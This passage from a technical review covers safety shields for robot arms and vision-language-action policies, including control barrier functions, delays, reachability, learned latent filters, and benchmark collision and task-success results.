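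A separate rule keeps the object a set distance from each terminal. A joint rule only forbids the object from being near both terminals at once. With a margin of 10 mm, an object 5 mm from one terminal and 40 mm from the other breaks the separate rule but not the joint one. The joint rule matches the physics, so one might expect it to let the robot finish more tasks at the same level of safety.

Without a rule, 26.9% of runs were hazardous. The separate rule with a 10 mm margin and the joint rule with a 20 mm margin both reduced this to 1.6%. Task success was nearly equal, at 44.3% with the separate rule and 42.7% with the joint rule. An object on its way to both terminals usually comes close to one first, so a separate rule with a wide enough margin catches the same runs.

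The robot's response after breaking a rule mattered much more. With the joint rule, moving away from the terminals left 1.6% of runs hazardous, as noted above. Holding still left 3.6% hazardous and cut task success to 14.6%. Searching for an allowed action close to the original command left 21.9% hazardous because the object stayed near the boundary.

These results were obtained with exact measurements. When Cao and colleagues added errors of typically 10 mm to the object's size, 12.0% of runs became hazardous under the separate rule. With errors of typically 20 mm in the terminals' positions, 9.4% did. The rate was lower because the position errors were independent of each other, whereas underestimating the object's size makes both gaps look too large. Even the best of these figures falls far short of a hard constraint. On a recycling line, it would be simpler to insulate one terminal before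 the robot starts work.

### How fences are tested

For moving zones, testers measure the distance left when the robot has stopped. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) requires this distance to cover the person's walking, their reach and the error in their measured position. In the worked example, that is 0.64 m plus the 0.2 m of margins, or 0.84 m. A tester can place a stationary dummy in the robot's path and check that at least 0.84 m is left, without asking anyone to walk towards a moving robot. For 3D laser sensors, COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* calls for a high-speed camera to record the test.

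As in the force tests, the tester should replace the policy with a worst-case script, here one that sends the robot toward the dummy at top speed. To check a map boundary, testers can shift the robot's estimated position by the largest expected error and then send the robot toward the boundary.

A test with a dummy in one pose is weak evidence that a learned detector works, because the detector may still miss a person who is kneeling, half hidden or carrying a large box. NVIDIA's design includes closed-loop tests with simulated camera images, which can cover thousands of such scenes, but the miss rate may be different for real people than for rendered ones.

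Testers also have to repeat the measurements as the robot ages. If worn brakes increase the stopping time in the example from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the stopping distance from 0.15 to 0.20 m, the required distance grows by 21 cm, slightly more than the margin.

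## How a shield corrects an unsafe action

In the battery recycling simulations, the robot's response at a boundary affected safety far more than the boundary's exact shape. The shield, which sits between the policy and the motors, computes that response. A shield has no access to how the policy chose an action, so any guarantee it provides must come from its own model of the robot and the surroundings.

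### Safe sets and barrier functions

Let x be the state, which is the positions and speeds of the robot and of anything it must avoid. An engineer picks a function h(x) that is positive when the constraint holds with a margin, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. It is forward invariant if a robot that starts in it always stays in it.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at its edge. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, this means ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. But this rule gives a controller nothing to act on until the robot is already at the limit. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict, because the robot could never move closer to anything. A control barrier function lets h fall, but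 more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so at the limit the condition is the same as Nagumo's. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) makes the common choice of multiplying h by a constant, also written α. If the robot uses its whole allowance, ḣ = −αh and h(t) = h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>. This curve approaches zero without reaching it, and a robot that uses less than its whole allowance stays above the curve.

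Suppose a robot hand is moving towards a wall at speed v, and h is the distance between them. Then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 10 per second, the hand may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 20 cm from the wall, 0.5 m/s at 5 cm and 0.1 m/s at 1 cm.

To choose among the allowed actions, the shield solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u<sub>policy</sub>‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

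where u<sub>policy</sub> is the policy's action and u is the action the robot will carry out. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the solution is that same action. Otherwise it is the nearest allowed one. Suppose the hand is 5 cm from the wall, and the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.3 along it. The shield lowers the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the other at 0.3, which turns the hand about 10 degrees from its intended direction.

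*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that applies this quadratic program to the output of a VLA. A vision-language model names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton, and a detector finds it in the camera image. Depth measurements from two viewpoints give a cloud of points on the object's surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the quadratic program adjusts the VLA's velocity command to satisfy the barrier condition.

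Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. The proof doesn't cover the robot's forearm or any other object on the table. The software may also break the assumption about enclosure, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, and those points could be the handle of a frying pan.

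### What one step of delay does

The proof that h never reaches zero assumes that the shield corrects the action continuously. A computer corrects it in steps and holds each command until the next. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) points out that the proof then covers only the first instant of each step.

Hu and colleagues' simulated arm runs at 20 steps a second, so each command lasts 0.05 seconds. With α = 10, a hand moving at the highest allowed speed covers half the remaining distance in one step (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). Starting 10 cm from the wall, it will be at 5 cm, then 2.5, then 1.25, and it never crosses the wall. With α = 30, which is equally valid in the continuous proof, the hand covers 1.5 times the remaining distance, so a single step takes it from 10 cm in front of the wall to 5 cm past it.

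In this example, α times the step length must not exceed 1, so α = 30 would require steps of 33 milliseconds or less. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) gives an upper bound on the step length for a wider class of systems. Engineers can also write the condition for steps from the start. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this by letting h lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step. The fraction is 0.5 for α = 10, but it would be 1.5 for α = 30, which the definition rules out.

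Suppose α is 10 again, but each command takes effect one step late, perhaps because the camera image takes 50 milliseconds to process.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed limit the shield computes | Speed during the next 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 cm | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 50 ms | 10 cm | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 100 ms | 5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 150 ms | 0 cm | 0 | 0.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | −2.5 cm | | |

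The hand crosses the wall by 2.5 cm, although every command met the barrier condition when the shield computed it. The guarantee assumes a stated step length and delay, and it no longer holds if the real robot is slower. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, warn that designing a controller in continuous time but running it in discrete steps can cause safety violations on hardware.

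One remedy is to lower α to 5. The distances are then 10, 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.1 cm, and the hand never reaches the wall, but the speed limit is halved at every distance. A better remedy is to keep α at 10 and account for the known delay. The shield has a record of the command already on its way, so it can base the next speed limit on where the hand will be when that limit takes effect. The distances are then 10, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 cm.

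*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) proves safety for systems that hold each command until the next control step and have a known delay, and demonstrates the method on a simulated Segway. The method covers the time between steps by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state the robot could reach within one step. Because the delay must be known, a wireless link whose delay varies between 20 and 200 milliseconds would have to be treated as a 200-millisecond link.

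### Working out the worst case in advance

The hand in this example can also change speed instantly, which no real arm can do. A real hand moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 cm to stop. At 20 cm from the wall, it hasn't touched anything, but a collision is already unavoidable. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no limit now can lead to states where failure is certain.

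So h has to include speed. For a hand that brakes in a straight line, an engineer can subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. If the hand needs 25 cm to stop from 1 metre per second, h is 5 cm when the wall is 30 cm away and −5 cm when it is 20 cm away. Leaving speed out can disable the shield if the policy commands torque. Torque changes the hand's speed first and its position only afterwards, so it has no immediate effect on ḣ when h depends only on position. *Practical Considerations* describes how a shield becomes inactive in such states and lets the policy's command through for at least one step.

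Finding a suitable h is much harder for an arm with seven joints. Reachability analysis computes one. It starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which the robot would fail whatever it did. The result is a value function V, the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it took the best possible actions from now on:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max<sub>u</sub> V(next state)}

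Here ℓ(x) is the current margin, such as the distance to the wall, and the maximum is taken over all available actions. Suppose a hand is moving toward the wall at 3 cm per step, and braking makes each step 1 cm shorter than the last. If the hand starts 5 cm from the wall and brakes at once, it is 3 cm away after one step and stops 2 cm away after the next, so V is 2 cm. If it starts 2 cm away, it would end up 1 cm beyond the surface even if it braked at once, so V is −1 cm. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero.

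V gives the largest possible safe set, so a shield based on it can wait until the last moment to override the policy. But the computation grows extremely fast with the number of quantities tracked. A table with 100 values for each quantity needs 10,000 entries for one position and one speed, and 10<sup>28</sup> for the angles and speeds of seven joints. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that, in practice, engineers have used the method for collision avoidance in models with few dimensions.

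### Keeping a stop available

A shield can avoid computing the whole safe set by checking one fallback maneuver at each step. It simulates the policy's action followed by a complete stop, and allows the action only if the whole sequence is safe. Otherwise the robot carries out the stop that the shield verified one step earlier.

The hand from the braking example moves 5 cm in each 50-millisecond step and needs 25 cm to stop. When it is 32 cm from the wall, another step would leave 27 cm, so it may continue. At 27 cm, another step would leave only 22 cm, so the hand brakes instead and stops 2 cm from the wall. The shield allows a step only after verifying that the robot can still stop safely at the end of it, so a robot that starts out safe remains safe after every step.

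Predictive safety filters search for a safe sequence of future actions using model predictive control techniques, which repeatedly plan a short way ahead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three other methods, which rely on a backup manoeuvre that the engineer supplies. It compares them by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which the policy's action passes through unchanged. The choice of manoeuvre affects these sets. If the only backup is braking, for instance, the robot will stop where it could have swerved past the obstacle.

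A robot can also stay safe forever without finishing its task. If the policy steers straight at a post, the nearest allowed action may be to stand still in front of it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and cases where the robot moves in a loop. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that make the system converge as well as stay safe, and tests them on a driver assistance problem. Such conditions are hard to state for a VLA because nobody has written down the motion that the policy should converge to.

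### Rules about sequences of events

Some constraints concern the order of events. A dead battery can make a humanoid fall, so an engineer might write the rule "never run out of charge away from the charger". To build a shield from this rule, a program divides the robot's possible situations into a limited number of states, each defined by details such as the number of rooms to the charger and the units of charge left. It then searches backwards for states from which the robot can no longer obey the rule, and blocks every action that leads to one.

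Suppose each move to another room uses one unit of charge. A robot two rooms from the charger with three units left may not go one room farther away, because it would then be three rooms away with two units. That move doesn't break the rule itself, but it makes a violation inevitable. There are few enough cases for the program to check them all, so the guarantee is exact for those states. But if a heavy box doubles the charge a move uses, the robot can still run out in the corridor.

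*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes recent work that combines such rules with reachability analysis. This work splits a rule about a sequence into several value functions, and the filter switches between them as the task progresses.

### Slowing down without leaving the path

Shields can cause a particular problem for diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into an action chunk by removing noise step by step. These policies learn from demonstrations in which no shield changed the arm's path. If a barrier function diverts the arm around somebody's hand, the arm may end up in a position unlike any in the demonstrations, where the policy's next chunk may be useless.

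Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by changing only the arm's speed. In the wall example, their path-consistent filter, PACS, would scale both parts of the velocity by the same factor, from 0.8 and 0.3 metres per second to 0.5 and 0.19, so the hand would keep its direction. The filter works as follows:

1. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm doesn't look unfamiliar to it. On the real robot, the arm uses the first six actions of each chunk, which cover 0.2 seconds.
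2. The software joins these actions into a path and computes the fastest motion along it that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a stop along the same path. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during that time, and all the space a person could reach, allowing for sensor delay, measurement error and the person's maximum speed and acceleration.
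4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm continues. If they do, it continues only when its energy would be low enough for harmless contact. Otherwise it carries out the last verified stop.

The permitted energy depends on the task. Römer and colleagues allow 0.265 joules against a hand that can move away, 0.014 against a trapped hand, and 0.001 for a fork that might touch an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 metres per second. When they allow no contact, the arm must have stopped before a person could reach it.

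In simulation, they ran three manipulation tasks 100 times each with a ball moving around on the table.

| Controller | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 91% |
| PACS with its safety checks switched off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 72% |
| PACS planning one action at a time, low-energy contact allowed | 44% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

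The safety checks barely reduced task success, but the software they need lowered it by 21 percentage points. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to small errors in converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements. The conversion was unnecessary on their real robot, where the policy's actions were already joint movements.

In the tests, a Franka FR3 arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The feeding measurements used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and a demonstration with a real person followed. A diffusion policy did all three tasks, and a small VLA called SmolVLA also did the handover. Over 30 runs of each combination, average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The arm never broke the safety condition with the filter, but without it the arm broke the condition 56% of the time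 and at least once in every run.

Zero violations in 120 filtered runs is still consistent with a true violation rate of 2.5% per run. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast given where a person might have reached, not that it hit anyone. The filter is designed to prevent the same condition, so the result is good evidence that the software works as designed, but weaker evidence that its assumptions about people are right.

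When Römer and colleagues used a control barrier function for the sorting task, the success rate was 43%, compared with 80% for PACS. The barrier function often pushed the arm to places the policy couldn't recover from. Each check took 0.20 milliseconds with PACS, compared with 0.64 with the barrier function. With nobody nearby, PACS's motion planning cut the time for a similar sorting task from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

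Staying on the path works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away. But if a vase stands on the path, a robot using PACS will stop in front of it and wait. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and left replanning around stationary ones to future work. A robot in a cluttered kitchen might need both approaches, bending the path around the vase and slowing down for the person.

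### What every guarantee assumes

All these shields rest on the same five assumptions, which can each fail in the wall example.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State | The shield knows where everything is, within a stated error | The wall is 3 cm away but the camera measures 5 cm, so the shield allows 0.5 m/s instead of 0.3 |
| Dynamics | The robot moves as the model predicts | An unmodelled load halves the deceleration, so stopping from 1 m/s takes 50 cm instead of 25 |
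| Actuator authority | The motors can carry out the corrected action | A door swings towards the hand at 1.5 m/s. At 5 cm, the hand must retreat at 1 m/s, but the arm can manage only 0.5 |
| Timing | Steps and delays are no longer than in the model | One late step puts the hand 2.5 cm past the wall |
| Feasible action | At least one action meets all the constraints together | A wall in front and a person behind require incompatible speeds |

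Constraints can conflict. Suppose the wall is 2 cm in front of the robot's hand, and a person's arm is 3 cm behind it and approaching at 0.6 metres per second. With α = 10, the wall limits the hand's forward speed to 0.2 metres per second, but the hand has to move forward at 0.3 or more to keep clear of the person. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, and the engineer must have decided beforehand what the robot does when this happens. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that show in advance whether such conflicts can arise, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

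Small errors in the state are easier to handle. Ames and colleagues show that if noise pushes the robot out of the safe set, the barrier condition drives it back. At h = −1 cm and α = 10, for example, the hand must retreat at 0.1 metres per second or faster. This helps if the engineer has placed the limit a few centimetres in front of the wall, but if h = 0 is the surface of someone's eye, the hand has already hit the eye by the time it retreats.

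The safety layer that Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) propose for general-purpose policies in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* requires the system's state, a model in which the motion depends linearly on the command, and constraints that are smooth functions. They argue that most robot arms used to train VLAs satisfy the requirements on state and dynamics. That is reasonable for the arm itself, whose joints have encoders, but the position of a child's hand has to come from a camera and, in most cases, a neural network.

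### Filters for hazards without geometry

Spilling a bag of sweets has no obvious distance function, because whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds, where the robot grips it and how fast the robot pulls. Nakamura and colleagues therefore apply reachability analysis inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action. The model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.

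Engineers label images as "spilled" or "not spilled" and train a classifier on them to replace the distance ℓ. The software then learns V by trying out actions in the world model, which causes no more real spills. It also learns a safety policy that picks the action with the highest V. At run time, the task policy controls the robot while the predicted V is above a threshold. If V falls below it, the safety policy takes over temporarily.

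For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings with an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, and the other 300 were split evenly between successes and spills. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned a bad way to lift the bag. The policy spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 runs without the filter and about 26% with it. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

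The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in colours it was not trained on. But it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The image encoder probably represented these bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

This turns the proof into an empirical claim. The equation for V is still valid, but it now describes a learned model of the world, a learned classifier defines failure, and another network approximates the solution. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. They acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances.

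One experiment tested learned safety filters on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. From 250 starting points where the exact solution avoided a collision, a filter working from images succeeded in 240. A filter that received the car's exact position succeeded in 246, so learning caused some failures even with perfect sensing.

Other researchers have let users adjust the constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image. Tabbara and colleagues' filter accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, it reduced collisions from 76% of episodes to 46%, and giving it the exact positions of all objects didn't reduce them further. They also tested how well eleven vision-language models could detect violations of such instructions from images. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected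 only 56.4%, so the researchers defined failures by measured distances instead.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) learn a score for each combination of state and action from about 500 simulated runs per task, without a model of the dynamics. They call the result an empirical safe set. Their assurance covers completing the task as demonstrated when objects are within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their expected positions.

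A world model is most dangerous when its predictions are wrong and nothing indicates the error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tries to detect such errors by training several predictors and treating a state as unsafe when their predictions differ. But the predictors can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the predictions still matched up to the moment it crashed.

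Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest V among them. They tested it against other filters in a total of 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

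Cao and Bansal also prove an upper bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the range their filter allows for. With the real arm's settings and a ten-second run, the error may exceed that range in up to 56% of steps, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 75%. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can make them different. A bound this loose is of little use for predicting whether the tomato will land in the bin, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

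## How shields perform in experiments

AEGIS, the shield that encloses the gripper and one obstacle in ellipsoids, comes with a proof that the two will not collide if perception is accurate. In a large published test, a collision still occurred in nearly a third of the runs with full arm motion.

Hu and colleagues built the test, SafeLIBERO, from simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. They added everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks, placing them near the target object in one version and across the arm's path in another. They ran the π0.5 policy 50 times in each of the 32 resulting scenes, for a total of 1,600 runs.

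| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free, gripper moves without turning | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Collision-free, full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, gripper moves without turning | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task completed, full motion | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The shield improved safety and also raised task success, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target object. The correction takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step.

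With full motion, an average run lasts 258 steps at 20 steps a second, or about 13 seconds. If 31.1% of runs include a collision, there is one such run for every 41 seconds of motion. That is very far from a hard constraint, but it isn't an injury rate. The scenes are designed to provoke collisions, and the benchmark's code counts any shift of the obstacle by more than 1 mm as a collision, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*.

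Other teams got similar results when they ran AEGIS. Agarwal used a different model to name the obstacle and found that 69.3% of runs were collision-free. *VLPSA* took the obstacle's name from the simulator, counted collisions differently, and measured 73.0%.

### Why the arm still hit things

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. The vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the software trimmed away too much of the obstacle's shape. They add that parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid sometimes hit obstacles too.

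Agarwal tested these explanations separately on the same 32 scenes, using a shield that extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

| Source of the obstacle's shape and position | Shield guards the gripper | Shield guards gripper, wrist and forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and depth | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| Exact values from the simulator | 21.9% | 14.4% |

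Exact perception lowered the share of runs with a collision by 9 to 11 percentage points, and guarding more of the arm lowered it by 6 to 8. Both explanations therefore account for some of the collisions, but not all, since 14.4% of runs still included one with both improvements. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) also used exact obstacle positions, and applied the constraints while π0.5 was generating its actions, but 17.2% of runs still included a collision.

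Agarwal's shield departs from the theory by leaving the elbow and upper arm unguarded, predicting the motion of the wrist and forearm only approximately, and holding each command for a whole step. If the optimisation has no solution, the software logs the problem and sends the policy's original action to the motors. That alone means the shield isn't a hard constraint. Stopping would be a better default for most arms.

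Some shields need more accurate perception than others. When Agarwal shifted the obstacle's ellipsoid by 25 mm, the shield kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 mm it kept 73%. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, found that a shield that predicts the outcome of each action chunk was much more sensitive to perception errors. This shield copies the simulator's exact state and simulates the policy's next half second of actions. If those actions would break a rule, such as by moving an unrelated object more than 5 mm, the shield tries 15 other chunks from the same policy. If all of them fail, it tries two short escape motions.

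On a set of ten longer tasks, a shield with an exact copy of the world raised the share of runs without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%, which still left 6% of runs unsafe. On another set, typical position errors of about 3 mm removed 70% of the improvement. The difference from Agarwal's result is probably due to margins. An ellipsoid that encloses the gripper with room to spare can tolerate an error of a few millimetres, but the same error can make a shield wrongly predict whether the arm will just brush a cup.

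Bolla also shows why a guarantee needs a bound on a sensor's worst error rather than its average error. A camera-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 mm on unrelated objects performed worse than artificial errors with about the same median. A tenth of its readings for those objects were off by at least 3.4 mm, and its errors were larger for the objects the robot was handling. Bolla's shield is also currently too slow for a real robot, because it takes five to eight seconds to compare alternatives and the robot moves for only a quarter of a second between decisions.

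### Safe runs that fail the task

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but they showed the comparison in videos, without counts. *Intervention-Robust VLA* reports counts for a similar filter on the same type of arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on several sets of demonstrations of equal size. In the ordinary set, obstacles stood on the table but never in the way.

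The results for π0.5 with familiar obstacles were:

| Demonstrations | Shield | Collision-free | Sponge task completed safely | Drawer task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

With a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, the shield prevented every collision, but the arm completed each task in only one run out of 20. The shield had pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the training data, and the policy couldn't recover. GR00T N1.5 had a completion rate of 40%, which rose to between 70% and 90% with the more varied demonstrations.

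The policies still needed the shield after retraining on varied demonstrations. Without it, the retrained π0.5 policies avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of sponge-task runs with familiar obstacles, but in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. Surprisingly, the policy trained on demonstrations of ways around an obstacle did worse than the one trained only on varied paths, though with 20 runs per setting, this difference could be due to chance.

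The small number of runs also limits what the perfect safety scores can show. At 95% confidence, a score of 20 out of 20 is consistent with a collision rate as high as 13.9%, about one run in seven. Pooling all 240 shielded runs with familiar obstacles lowers this limit to about 1.2%, but this assumes the risk was the same for both tasks, both models and all three kinds of training.

The real arm may have scored higher than the simulated one because its tests were easier. Its familiar cases used two table layouts with one obstacle each, compared with 32 scenes in SafeLIBERO. A simulator also registers every 1 mm nudge, which a person watching a real table could miss.

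Other remedies don't require new demonstrations. The path-consistent filter PACS avoids the problem by slowing the arm without diverting it, but it can't get past an obstacle that stays put. The method in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the policy's action chunk to check whether its path is blocked. If so, the software proposes a route around the obstacle and back to the original path, and the shield favours safe actions that follow that route. On SafeLIBERO, this method completed 49.7% of runs without a collision, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. The difference is eight runs out of 320, which could easily be chance.

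### Guarding the whole arm and what it holds

A shield that guards only the robot's body can let a carried object, such as a pan, hit an obstacle. Among the runs counted as collisions in Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the robot itself touched the obstacle in 82% of those without a shield but only 48% of those with one. Something else must have moved the obstacle in the other runs, and an object in the gripper is a likely cause.

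The full-body shield in *VLPSA* also guards the object in the gripper. It works as follows:

1. Depth measurements divide the space around the arm into small cells, each marked free or occupied.
2. The software solves Poisson's equation, which physicists also use for electric fields, over the free space. The solution is zero at every surface and positive in between, so it can serve as the barrier function h.
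3. The shield applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm.
4. When the gripper picks something up, the software encloses the object in a volume and adds points on its surface.

The proof covers the whole arm and the object if the map includes every obstacle, the object doesn't slip outside the volume around it, and the motors follow the corrected speeds closely enough.

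On SafeLIBERO, 91.2% of runs were collision-free, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS and 23.1% without a shield. Without the added points for the held object, the collision-free rate fell to 76.7%, so most of the gain over AEGIS came from accounting for that object. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks in how the simulator handles contact.

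With the extra protection, the arm completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% under AEGIS. It completed 52.1% without a collision, close to the 54.4% under AEGIS. In tasks that varied the object to be picked up, it completed 39.0%, compared with 49.5% with no shield. After a diversion, the policy sometimes directed the arm to pick up an object that the shield was keeping it away from.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly large effect from a shield that guards the gripper and its load. The shield treats everything the depth camera detects as an obstacle, except the things the robot must touch to do its task. Before releasing an action chunk, it predicts the motion and cuts the chunk off before the first step that would come too close to an obstacle. If the first action is unsafe, the arm retreats a short distance.

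The original π0.5 broke a constraint in 71.1% of 900 simulated runs. A version trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations did so in 52.6%, and adding the shield to that version reduced the figure to 6.1%. The shield reduced violations far more than the training did, but it depends on a vision-language model to identify what the robot may touch. If that model confuses the bowl with the hand holding it, the shield will let the gripper close on the hand.

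*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a more modest guarantee for the arm as a whole, that collisions are unlikely in a precise statistical sense but not impossible. The method finds safe regions around the arm's current joint angles and restricts the policy to actions inside them. In tests on two types of robot, in simulation and on hardware, it reduced task performance by less than half as much as the best existing shield.

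Simulations leave out some of the hardest conditions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another benchmark for VLAs, says its simulation can't fully capture real contact dynamics, hardware delays and unpredictable human behaviour. *VLPSA* therefore tested its shield on a real arm moving a banana into a bowl. Two lidars and two stereo cameras fed the map, and the shield ran 150 times a second. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The barrier function stayed positive throughout, and the arm completed the task twice.

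This shows that the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but a single trial can't establish a failure rate. The arm must be allowed to touch the banana, so the software erases everything in a box around the banana from the map. That would include the fingers of someone reaching for it.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS measures the obstacle once, at the start of a run. If someone then slides a glass 30 cm across the table, the shield still covers the spot where the glass used to be. Agarwal keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and moves its centre using optical flow, which tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. The update takes about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and runs every fifth control step.

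Agarwal tested the shield with obstacles that stood still, circled, moved back and forth or slid away. Averaged over these conditions, the shield reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. When the obstacle slid 30 cm away, tracking it reduced collisions from 30.3% to 22.4%, and knowing its exact shape and motion would have reduced them to 18.4%.

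The obstacles moved at only 50 millimetres per second, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second is 32 times as fast. The method assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height and doesn't turn much, which suits a sliding glass better than a reaching arm. Agarwal doesn't claim a guarantee for moving obstacles, because the barrier condition leaves out their speed and the position estimate is always slightly out of date. In six of 624 runs, the naming model selected a plausible but wrong phrase, so the shield guarded the wrong object.

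In a test with a small physical robot arm, a person carried an obstacle across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in three of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The shield probably does reduce contact, but the true contact rate with it could still be as high as 42%.

The barrier condition in *VLPSA* includes the obstacle's motion, and the real arm recomputed its barrier function 40 times a second. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 cm between updates.

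### Finding obstacles through the policy's own attention

A shield also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch at each moment, so that it doesn't treat that object as an obstacle. Querying a large vision-language model at every step is too slow. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead identify the object using the VLA's own attention heads, the small units in a transformer that weigh how much each part of the input matters to the current calculation. They found one head in π0.5 that concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach.

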